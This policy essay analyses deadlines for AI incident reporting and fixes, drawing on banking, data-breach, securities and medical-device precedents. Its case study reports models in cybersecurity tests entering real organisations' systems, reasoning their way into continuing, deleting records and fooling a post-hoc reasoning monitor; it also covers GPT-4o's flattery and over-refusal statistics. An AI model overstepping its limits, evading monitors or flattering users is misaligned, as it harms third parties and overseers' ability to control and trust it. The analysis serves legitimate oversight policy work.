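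The state laws can still produce binding deadlines indirectly. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. If a company's framework said it would restrict a dangerous model within 24 hours, the company would have to meet that deadline.

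This gives a cautious company a reason to promise to respond "promptly" rather than by a fixed deadline, because the vaguer promise is much harder to enforce. Developers must publish a justification when they make a material change to the framework, so a company that replaced "24 hours" with "promptly" would at least have to explain the change publicly. Customers or insurers might also prefer a firm commitment. But the law still doesn't penalise a company for making a vague promise.

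### The federal bills

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's deadlines could remain in place.

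Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would have to wait for an answer, so the regulator's response time would matter most. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and these evaluators might learn of an incident before any report was due. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the break-in example, that could give the other company a claim even if the developer had no duty to report. Without damage, though, the claim might be worth little. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

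### Filings and enforcement so far

There is little public record so far. California's Office of Emergency Services has been receiving reports under SB 53 since January 2026, but its first anonymised annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's law has not yet taken effect. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules in August 2026, and Article 73 has probably not yet required anyone to report.

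California's first summary may be hard to interpret. If it lists no incidents, the reason could be that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to report, or that the definition excluded what did happen. Anonymised entries will also make it hard for outsiders to check whether a company reported an event they already knew about. Germany's NetzDG figures were hard to interpret for a similar reason.

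The European Commission missed its own deadline under the AI Act, which required it to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and asked for comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). The Commission has also published a reporting template for general-purpose models, which states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies' lawyers less worried about reporting early.

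### Arguments over the length

Supporters of New York's 72-hour deadline present it as a safety improvement. An announcement on the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* page lists it among the "key additional protections" that go beyond California's law. California's vetoed 2024 bill also had a 72-hour deadline, which Future of Privacy Forum counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. The legislature extended the deadline to 15 days in SB 53, but critics still argued that the bill's requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation. National Law Review, which advises businesses, calls even the 15-day deadline "strict".

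A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes the purpose of reporting as making sure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". Tracking events and addressing them call for different deadlines. Officials who want to keep a reliable record of incidents lose little by waiting 15 days and may get a better report. But to warn other developers about an ongoing attack, they need to hear within hours, even if half the details later turn out to be wrong.

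The industry's objection to 72 hours is strongest if the first report has to be complete and the company could face consequences for mistakes in it. The objection is much weaker in California and New York, where the report needs only a few basic facts and not the cause, so a developer can write it in an afternoon. Deciding whether the event qualifies is harder, and under New York's standard of reasonable belief, the developer has to decide before the investigation is over.

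The European code avoids much of this dispute by separating a quick first report from a full explanation later. New York could add a similar second stage without changing its 72-hour deadline, and California could shorten its 15-day deadline without expecting developers to understand every fault sooner.

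## What to expect from rules that demand fast reports

A mistaken report does much less damage than a mistaken removal. The company can correct it a week later, and nobody loses a post or a service in the meantime. It mainly affects the regulator, whose staff spend time on an event that didn't matter and may have less time for one that did. Short deadlines are therefore easier to justify for reports than for removals. Companies may still report far too much or hardly anything, depending on how much trouble a report causes them and how likely the regulator is to notice a missing one.

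### The reporting threshold

Let p be the chance that an event is reportable, d the chance that the regulator detects a company's silence, F the penalty for silence and C the cost of filing. A company that considers only these costs will report when

p × d × F > C, which is the same as p > C / (d × F).

Suppose filing a report costs $20,000, mostly in lawyers' and engineers' time, and the penalty for not filing is $1 million, the maximum for one violation in California. If the regulator catches every failure to report, filing is cheaper than the expected penalty once the chance that an event is reportable exceeds 2%, so the company reports almost anything odd. If the regulator catches one failure in ten, that threshold rises to 20%. If it catches one in a hundred, the threshold is 200%, which no probability can reach, so the company doesn't report even an event that it knows to be reportable.

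C can be much larger than the lawyers' bill. The law firm White & Case (2026) warns that a company that has notified one European regulator may face parallel proceedings over the same facts in several member states. F can also be larger than the fine, since customers may leave a company that hid an incident. So the size of the fine doesn't reliably predict how much companies will report.

A low threshold for reporting can leave a regulator worse informed. Suppose AI developers notice 1,000 unusual events in a year. Fifty of them each have a 60% chance of being reportable, and the other 950 each have a 3% chance. The regulator has enough staff to investigate 100 reports.

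| | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 50 | 1,000 |
| Reportable events among them | 30 | about 58 |
| Reports investigated | 50 | 100 |
| Reportable events investigated | 30 | about 6 |

With the lower threshold, the regulator receives nearly twice as many important reports but investigates only a fifth as many, assuming officials pick reports at random. Most of the problem would disappear if each report described the event well enough for officials or a language model to sort the reports.

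### Banks and suspicious transactions

Defensive reporting means filing reports of doubtful value to avoid a penalty for not reporting. Banks are the classic example. An American bank must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a government agency, about any transaction it considers suspicious. The definition of "suspicious" is deliberately vague so that money launderers can't learn exactly what to avoid.

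Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how a bank behaves when the government fines it for failing to report money laundering but never for filing needless reports. The bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal of whether the transaction involves laundering, and then decides whether to report it. A report is too short to convey how strongly the bank suspects laundering, so investigators learn only that the bank filed one. If they later prove laundering in a transaction that the bank didn't report, they fine the bank.

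As an invented example, suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, 100 of which are laundering, and its signal is right 80% of the time. The signal is then high for 260 transactions, of which 80 are laundering (31%), and low for 740, of which 20 are laundering (under 3%). Suppose also that monitoring costs $20 per transaction, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that the bank doesn't report.

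- Monitoring everything and reporting the 260 high signals costs $46,000. It covers 80 laundering transactions, of which the government would have caught four, so it saves the bank four fines. The bank will do this only if the fine is at least $11,500.
- Reporting the other 740 as well costs a further $74,000 and saves one more fine on average. The bank will do this if the fine is above $74,000.

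When the fine is between those two amounts, the bank reports only suspicious-looking transactions, and 31% of its reports concern laundering. Above $74,000, it reports every transaction, and the share falls to 10%, no better than picking transactions at random. Takáts shows that very high fines can lead to no more successful prosecutions than very low ones.

The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The government already investigates those crimes harder, so it is more likely to uncover them when a bank doesn't report them. If it uncovered 20% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, the bank in the example would report everything once the fine passed $18,500. Legislators tend to raise fines and scrutiny together instead, as they did in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They may be tempted to do the same after a serious AI incident.

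Takáts compared the model with American data. FinCEN's fines for missing reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct they reported was suspicious.

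These trends fit the model but don't prove it. Prosecutors may have moved staff to terrorism cases after 2001. The figures also count only cases where laundering was the most serious charge, so they leave out reports that helped convict someone of drug trafficking.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections, using other banks as a control group. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can check whether a bank monitors its transactions properly, which may be why inspections didn't just lead banks to file more defensive reports.

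Takáts suggests lower fines, a fee for each report, or a period without fines for banks that have reported well. A fee makes sense for banks that file hundreds of thousands of reports a year. Charging for AI incident reports would probably be a mistake, because only a few companies develop models large enough for the state laws to apply, and an official could read everything they sent. The greater danger is that developers report too little, particularly about events inside the company that no outsider would notice. I expect defensive reporting mainly after events that customers or journalists already know about, where d is close to one.

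### Data breaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to notify the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company can send missing details later. Regulators can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to notify, but it faces no penalty for notifying needlessly. So if an employee emails a customer's invoice to the wrong person, a cautious lawyer will probably recommend notifying.

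The European Commission has proposed changing this in another part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that also postponed much of the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, companies would notify authorities only of higher-risk breaches, would have 96 hours instead of 72 to do so, and would use a common template. They would probably no longer have to report the misdirected invoice, but would still have to report stolen medical records.

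These changes solve different problems. An extra 24 hours lets a company write a better notice but hardly affects whether it sends one. The higher risk threshold reduces the number of notices, and would do so even if the deadline stayed at 72 hours. A legislator worried about defensive reporting should therefore start with the definition of a reportable event.

The authorities that receive the notices support both changes. In EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the EU's own data protection supervisor expect the changes to greatly reduce the burden on organisations without weakening protection for individuals. Regulators rarely ask for less information, so their support suggests that many of the current notices are little use to them. But it doesn't measure how useful the notices are, and the regulators may also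 have been thinking of their own workload.

The proposal has moved slowly. In May 2026, Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus*, an alert from an Italian law firm, described the data protection part as considerably more contested than the AI part. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, Parliament recorded a draft committee report in June.

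The package would also create a single website for reporting cyber incidents under several EU laws (LexBlog, 2025). This would lower C, because a company hit by one attack could file once instead of several times. White & Case expects only a limited benefit, because some parallel duties would remain outside the system.

### Cyber incidents at listed companies

Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days, under Item 1.05 of a public form called the 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, though it must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident.

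Many of the first companies to file did so defensively. The law firm Greenberg Traurig found that in the first months companies reported early, gave few details, and either hedged on whether the incident was material or said it wasn't. None reported a material effect on its finances or operations. In May 2024, Gerding, then a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, asked companies to stop using Item 1.05 for incidents that were immaterial or that they had not yet assessed (*Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents*). He wrote that such filings could "dilute the value" of those about material incidents, and pointed companies to Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary disclosures.

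Companies seem to have followed this advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counts 41 companies that disclosed new incidents from April 2024 to early 2025, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. Six of those 15 described a material impact. The numbers are small, but readers now have better reason to think that an incident disclosed under Item 1.05 matters.

Officials made the change by giving companies a separate channel for doubtful cases, without needing to extend the deadline or lower the fine. An AI regulator could do the same, with one form for incidents that meet the legal definition and a shorter one for near misses. Officials could then read the incident reports immediately and study the near misses for patterns.

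The official count is harder to interpret when companies can also report incidents under other headings. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) classified filings by their content and found 309 about cyber incidents, only 48 of them under Item 1.05. Even after the rule took effect, about two-thirds of the incidents appeared under other headings. Counting only Item 1.05 filings would show no incidents before the rule and miss most of those after it. A sudden rise in reported AI incidents after a new law would be just as easy to misread.

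### Late reports on medical devices

US medical device manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For certain events they have only five working days, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) compared the date each manufacturer said it learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report. They covered September 2019 to December 2022. The figures below come from BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, and I calculated the percentages.

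| Type of event | Reports | Known to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injuries | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunctions | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

A report counts as late here if it arrived more than 30 days after the manufacturer learned of the event. Two-thirds of the late reports took more than 180 days. BMJ Group gives a higher total of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline, but that includes 685,094 with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Without those, 16% of reports were late.

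The FDA received about 3,600 reports a day in this period, so reporting rules can produce many reports and still get a lot of them late. Manufacturers reported deaths on time more often than malfunctions, which is reassuring. But reports on the highest-risk devices were late more often than reports on the lowest-risk ones (22.4% versus 6.9% of reports with valid dates).

Three of the 3,028 manufacturers, and 13 devices, accounted for more than half of the late reports. If 30 days were too short, late reports would probably be spread across more manufacturers. Everhart and colleagues could not tell why manufacturers were late, or whether the delays harmed patients. A company may have withheld bad news or had a poor system for handling complaints. Everhart and colleagues suggest more active enforcement, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. A regulator could start with those three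 manufacturers.

The study relied on manufacturers to state when they had learned of an event, so a company could make a late report look on time by claiming to have learned of the event later than it did. AI developers could do the same under any law that starts the deadline at discovery, unless they had to record when engineers first raised an alarm.

### Reporting in stages

Two EU cybersecurity laws require companies to report in stages, as the EU's code of practice does for AI models. The NIS2 Directive covers operators of important services such as energy, transport and hospitals. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of products with digital components, and has separate rules for security flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

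| Stage | NIS2: significant incident | Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours: whether the company suspects a malicious act, and whether other countries may be affected | Within 24 hours: the flaw, and the countries where the company knows it has sold the product |
| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours: first assessment of severity and effects | Within 72 hours: general nature of the flaw, and what users can do |
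| Final report | One month after the fuller notice: likely cause, effects and remedies | 14 days after a remedy is available: details of the flaw and the remedy |

The first two deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the problem. The early warning requires so little that a company can hardly object to having only 24 hours. Under NIS2, the authority should normally respond within 24 hours of receiving the warning and offer advice if the company asks for help. This gives the company a reason to report besides avoiding fines.

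There is little evidence on whether reporting in stages improves companies' reports. The closest evidence comes from the American securities rule, which lets a company file before it knows the full impact of an incident and requires an amendment within four business days of learning more. Greenberg Traurig found that the amendments mostly confirmed that operations had resumed and that there was no material impact. They also left out when the company had learned the new information, so nobody could check whether the company had met the deadline.

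This result is discouraging for staged reporting, but lawyers have good reason to keep these filings short because they are public and investors can sue over them. A confidential report to a safety regulator might contain more. If a form asked for specific facts at each stage, including when the company learned them, the company would also find it harder to comply by just announcing that business had returned to normal.

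### The 2026 cybersecurity-test incidents

During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) and two later posts let readers compare when the incidents happened with when Anthropic found and understood them.

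| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems |
| April or later | Three other models do the same in separate incidents, the earliest in April |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests, finds signs of internet access and stops its cybersecurity tests |
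| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and begins contacting the three organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models' own behaviour |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident and publishes a longer analysis |

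Once Anthropic started looking, it identified three incidents in two days and published an account six days later. That was well within California's 15-day deadline, although the state's law probably didn't require a report. But the earliest of the three had happened between 85 and 114 days before Anthropic identified it, and the January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. The 12 days between a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day one make little difference when incidents go unnoticed for months.

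Anthropic's explanation took longer. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the models had mostly acted on a false belief about where they were. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said it believed. For the most damaging of the first three incidents, Anthropic had described access to credentials and a database in July, and in September it added that the model had deleted records.

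Suppose a law had covered these incidents and its deadline had started on 24 July. The company could have reported roughly the following.

| Report | Due | What it could have contained | What it would probably have lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 25 July | Models had entered three organisations' systems during tests; all such tests had stopped | The organisations' own findings; a confirmed cause |
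| 72 hours | 27 July | The models and organisations involved; a probable misconfiguration | A full account of the harm |
| 15 days | 8 August | The public account of 30 July, with any news from the organisations | The revised explanation, and perhaps the January incident |

The 24-hour report would have been short, but an official could have used it to tell other developers to check whether their test environments were really closed, which they could have done without knowing why the models behaved as they did. The 15-day report would have looked much more complete, but it would have contained an explanation that the company dropped within about three weeks. If the law had required nothing further, the regulator might still have that explanation on file.

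Even the September analysis was not final. Anthropic had found no single root cause for the reasoning of the most worrying model and had not studied the January incident in the same depth. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks. Anyone writing a rule with a single deadline would have to choose between an early warning and a reliable explanation, and this case suggests the two can come more than six weeks apart.

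Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident publicly two days earlier. If OpenAI had instead reported the incident confidentially to a state office, that would not have prompted Anthropic's review unless the office had passed on a warning. Legislators who want reports to help other companies should therefore also set a deadline for the regulator to tell developers what to check.

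### The incentive not to look

A law that starts its deadline when a company discovers an incident can discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that never reads its test records may have nothing to report, and so no deadline to miss. If a review costs $200,000 and might lead to several reports, a company that considers only the reporting law has no reason to pay for the review. In Takáts's model, by contrast, a bank can't protect itself by not monitoring, because the government can fine it even if it never monitored the transaction.

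Companies have other reasons to look for incidents, such as protecting their customers and avoiding lawsuits. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs apparently without any legal duty to do so, but only after a competitor's disclosure. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests, sometimes as they ran, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

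Sampling is a weak way to find rare events. The three incidents that Anthropic found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six, a 10% sample a 47% chance, and a 50% sample a 98% chance. Software can now read every record, so a duty to monitor could reasonably require developers to check all high-risk tests.

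Such a duty would need to cover how well the monitoring works, or a company could satisfy it with software that rarely finds anything. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because it left out a set of records that the company did not realise had involved internet access. A later search covered about 481 million records. Anthropic also tried out new monitoring software that reads a model's reasoning after a test, and found that it would have missed the most worrying incident because the monitor also accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught these behaviours reliably. A regulator could ask developers to run their monitors on records of past incidents and report how many they catch.

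Legislators could also count the deadline from when a company should have known about an incident. Companies would no longer benefit from not looking for incidents, but they and officials would argue over what a competent developer would have noticed and when. A duty to carry out specific checks is easier to enforce.

Whistleblower protection helps when somebody inside the company already knows about an incident. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who work on safety risks if they disclose a serious danger. If this protection raised the chance of detection from one in ten to one in two, the threshold in the first example would fall from 20% to 4%. It would not help with the incidents in Anthropic's old records, since nobody at the company knew about them.

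For those, protection for early reporters is more useful. A company that searches its records may find an incident that is months old, and it will hesitate to search if it expects a fine for not noticing sooner. A law could waive or reduce penalties for lateness when a company promptly reports an incident it finds in its own review. NIS2 has a modest version of this protection, since notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. American aviation goes further. Pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they caused an accident or committed a crime.

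The waiver should cover only the fine for reporting late, so that organisations whose systems a model had entered could still claim compensation. It should also exclude companies that knew about an incident and deliberately delayed reporting it, though officials would often need a whistleblower to prove that.

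## What to expect from rules that demand fast fixes or withdrawal

A hasty repair or withdrawal affects everyone who uses the model, unlike a mistaken report. Legislators who want a deadline for fixing an AI model need to know what engineers can do in a day or a month, and what tends to go wrong when they hurry.

### Five ways to change a deployed model

The times below are rough estimates, and they assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers.

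| Method | Usual time | Who feels the change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions to the model | Minutes to hours | Everyone using that product | The model follows them inconsistently, or users talk it out of them |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Hours for a crude one, weeks for a good one | People whose requests resemble dangerous ones | It blocks harmless requests and misses reworded dangerous ones |
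| Switching off a feature | Minutes to hours | Everyone who uses the feature | Harmless uses stop too, and some people find another route |
| Rollback | About a day | Everyone using the model | The older version has the same fault, or lacks later repairs |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Everyone using the model | The fault survives in another form, or a new one appears |

Most chatbots read hidden text (a system prompt) before each conversation. An engineer can add an instruction to it, and the next conversation will more or less follow that instruction. The model stays the same, so the tendency that caused the problem is still there. Companies that build products on the model usually write their own system prompts, so the correction may never reach them.

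A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request before it reaches the model, or the model's answer before it reaches the user. The first version might be a list of words, or a language model given a one-paragraph description of what to block. A better version needs many examples of dangerous requests and of harmless ones that look similar.

Switching off a feature works well when the danger comes from a feature that can be separated from the rest, such as image editing. It doesn't help much with bad medical advice, because no switch controls that. A developer can roll back to an older version only if it has kept that version and has enough computers ready to run it.

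Retraining changes a model more deeply than other fixes do. OpenAI, for instance, shows a model examples of good answers, then has it write its own, scores them on several measures and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To remove a fault, engineers change the examples or the scoring, then test everything again. OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year, which gives some idea of the normal pace.

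None of these methods works on copies of an open-weight model, one whose trained numbers anyone can download. The developer can take down its own download page, publish a corrected version and ask hosting companies to remove the old one. Those steps would reach many ordinary users, but someone with a copy on a private computer can run it offline, without the developer's filters or system prompt, and doesn't have to install the correction. The people most likely to keep a dangerous version are those who want it because it is dangerous. A law could set a deadline for the developer to stop distributing such a model, but it couldn't sensibly require the developer to recall it.

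### GPT-4o: a rollback in about two days

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they started a rollback, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

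No law required any of this. A rule giving OpenAI 24 hours to contain the problem would have changed little, since the new system prompt was ready the same night. But if the rule had required OpenAI to finish the rollback in that time, it would have pressured engineers to rush the one step they were deliberately taking slowly.

The rollback removed more than the fault, because the update also contained changes meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent information. OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together made the model more flattering, so there was no obvious single change to remove. European law already discourages software makers from this kind of bundling. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) notes that, under the act, security updates should come separately from new features where applicable.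 An AI developer that released changes one at a time would have less to undo, though it would also need more rounds of testing.

Users suffered most of the harm in the days before anyone acted, and a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened that period. OpenAI's standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

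### Grok: twelve days of partial restrictions

The Grok case was much more serious, and governments did set deadlines. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 people were using Grok, the xAI chatbot built into X, to "undress" photographs of real women and children.

| Date in January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | India orders X to take the images down and report on its actions within 72 hours |
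| 5 | Ofcom, the British regulator, gives X until 9 January to explain what it is doing |
| 9 | Grok limits image generation to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation; hours later, X announces a restriction for all users |

*Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) describes India's notice as giving X 72 hours to remove images and submit a report. The government also told X to review Grok's technology and governance and fix any shortcomings, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X could have met the 72-hour deadline by deleting every existing image and sending its report, even if Grok kept making new ones.

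The restriction of 9 January probably reduced the number of abusive images, and payment details make users easier to trace. But it was both too narrow and too broad. Paying subscribers could still undress pictures of women, as NYU Stern's *The Grok Nudify Controversy* points out, while people who didn't pay could no longer make even harmless pictures, such as one of a cat.

The second restriction was better targeted. X announced it on Wednesday 14 January (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers, according to Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content*. The announcement covered the Grok account on X, but people could also use Grok through its own app and website. Reuters reporters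 who tested Grok later that month still obtained sexualised images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. Ofcom (2026) welcomed the change but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

It is hard to tell which government, if any, caused the second restriction, because it came 12 days after India's notice, a few days after the two national blocks and hours after California's announcement. The blocks were the bluntest measure, because Indonesians and Malaysians who used Grok for translation or programming lost it as well. They were also the only government action that immediately stopped ordinary users in those countries from making new images. The delay mainly harmed the people in the photographs, most of whom were not really X's customers.

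X could have switched off all editing of photographs of people on 2 January and restored the harmless uses later. Google had taken a similar step two years earlier over a much less harmful fault.

### Gemini: a pause that lasted six months

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, and it did so even when the request made that inappropriate. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. A few days later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but Google did not begin restoring it until the end of August, first for some paying users.

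No legal deadline applied to the suspension or to the repair. The suspension was far broader than the fault, since someone who wanted a picture of a dentist for a leaflet lost the feature along with people who wanted pictures set in 1943. The loss to those users was modest, because other companies offered similar tools. The suspension also meant that Google's engineers didn't have to devise a repair while the public was still getting faulty pictures.

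### When a crude filter is worth using

Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Engineers can deploy an emergency filter tonight that stops 950 of the dangerous requests but also blocks 0.5% of the harmless ones, about 500,000 a day. With another week's work, they could cut the wrongly blocked requests to 50,000 a day and still stop the same number of dangerous ones. Nearly everything either version blocks is harmless, as with a platform's filter on all uploads.

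Let H be the average harm from a dangerous request that gets through, and B the average cost of blocking a harmless one. The emergency filter does more good than harm when

950 × H > 500,000 × B, or roughly H > 526 × B.

If blocking a harmless request wastes 10 cents' worth of the user's time, H must be above $53, or above about $5 for the better filter. The harms in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on severity.

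| Dangerous output | Harm per request (H) | Emergency filter: net benefit per day | Better filter: net benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a bad business plan | $1 | −$49,050 | −$4,050 |
| A convincing scam message | $20 | −$31,000 | $14,000 |
| A sexualised image of a real person | $5,000 | $4.70 million | $4.75 million |
| Weapons advice with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 billion in damage | $100,000 | $94.95 million | $94.99 million |

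For the sexualised images, waiting a week for the better filter would spare harmless users about $315,000 worth of trouble but cost victims about $33 million. For the scam messages, waiting is the better choice, so a law requiring a filter within 24 hours would do more harm than good. A single deadline for every kind of AI incident will therefore be wrong for many of them.

The 10 cents is an average, and some mistakes can cost far more. Suppose one in every thousand blocked requests comes from someone like a nurse asking about an overdose, and blocking it costs $500. The average cost would then rise to about 60 cents and the threshold to about $316. The filter would still be worth using against sexualised images, but people like the nurse should have a way round it.

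Engineers can often do better by narrowing where the filter operates. If all the dangerous requests go through image editing, and image editing makes up 1% of traffic, they can run the emergency filter only there. It would still stop 950 dangerous requests but block only about 5,000 harmless ones a day, a bigger improvement than the week's work on the general filter.

Dangerous users may also try again after being blocked. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures and may do better than that. Harmless users often give up because they have no special reason to persist. The filter can therefore end up stopping fewer dangerous users while still turning away as many harmless ones.

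Over-refusal, an AI model's refusal of harmless requests, has become less of a problem in the best published systems. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a set of filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round its model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, and raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype had refused far too many requests for general use. In January 2026, the company reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer version. At 100 million requests a day, the 2025 filters would add about 380,000 refusals a day, and the newer version would refuse about 50,000.

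These figures are close to those of the two filters in the example, but Anthropic took about a year to make the improvement, rather than a week. The comparison is loose because its engineers were also working on cost and resistance to attack. Still, it suggests that a company facing a new danger may have to use a crude filter for longer than it first expects. Both rates are averages over all traffic, and a biology teacher may get many more refusals than someone asking for recipes.

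One-sided penalties could worsen over-refusal just as they can cause over-removal, because a company fined only for dangerous answers would ignore most of B. Commercial pressure discourages over-refusal, since users who meet too many refusals can switch to a competitor, but this pressure is weaker if all the competitors are under the same rule.

### Deadlines for software patches

Deadlines have worked better in software security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its maker did not intend. Researchers who find one usually tell the maker, or vendor, before telling the public.

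*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimated that publicly disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a steady 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would raise it to about 2.5%, and the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure too.

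Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, uses the threat of publication to enforce a deadline. It gives a vendor 90 days, with up to 14 more if a patch is nearly ready, and then publishes the details whether or not a patch exists. For flaws that attackers are already using, the limit is seven days, and a vendor can ask for three more (Willis, 2021).

Before the team adopted this policy, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019, since updated). Of 1,927 flaws reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra two weeks. The other 60, about 3%, became public without a patch. Schoen (2022) reports that the average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over three years. Project Zero is assessing its own policy here, but vendors clearly can meet a fixed deadline for repairs,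 even without fines.

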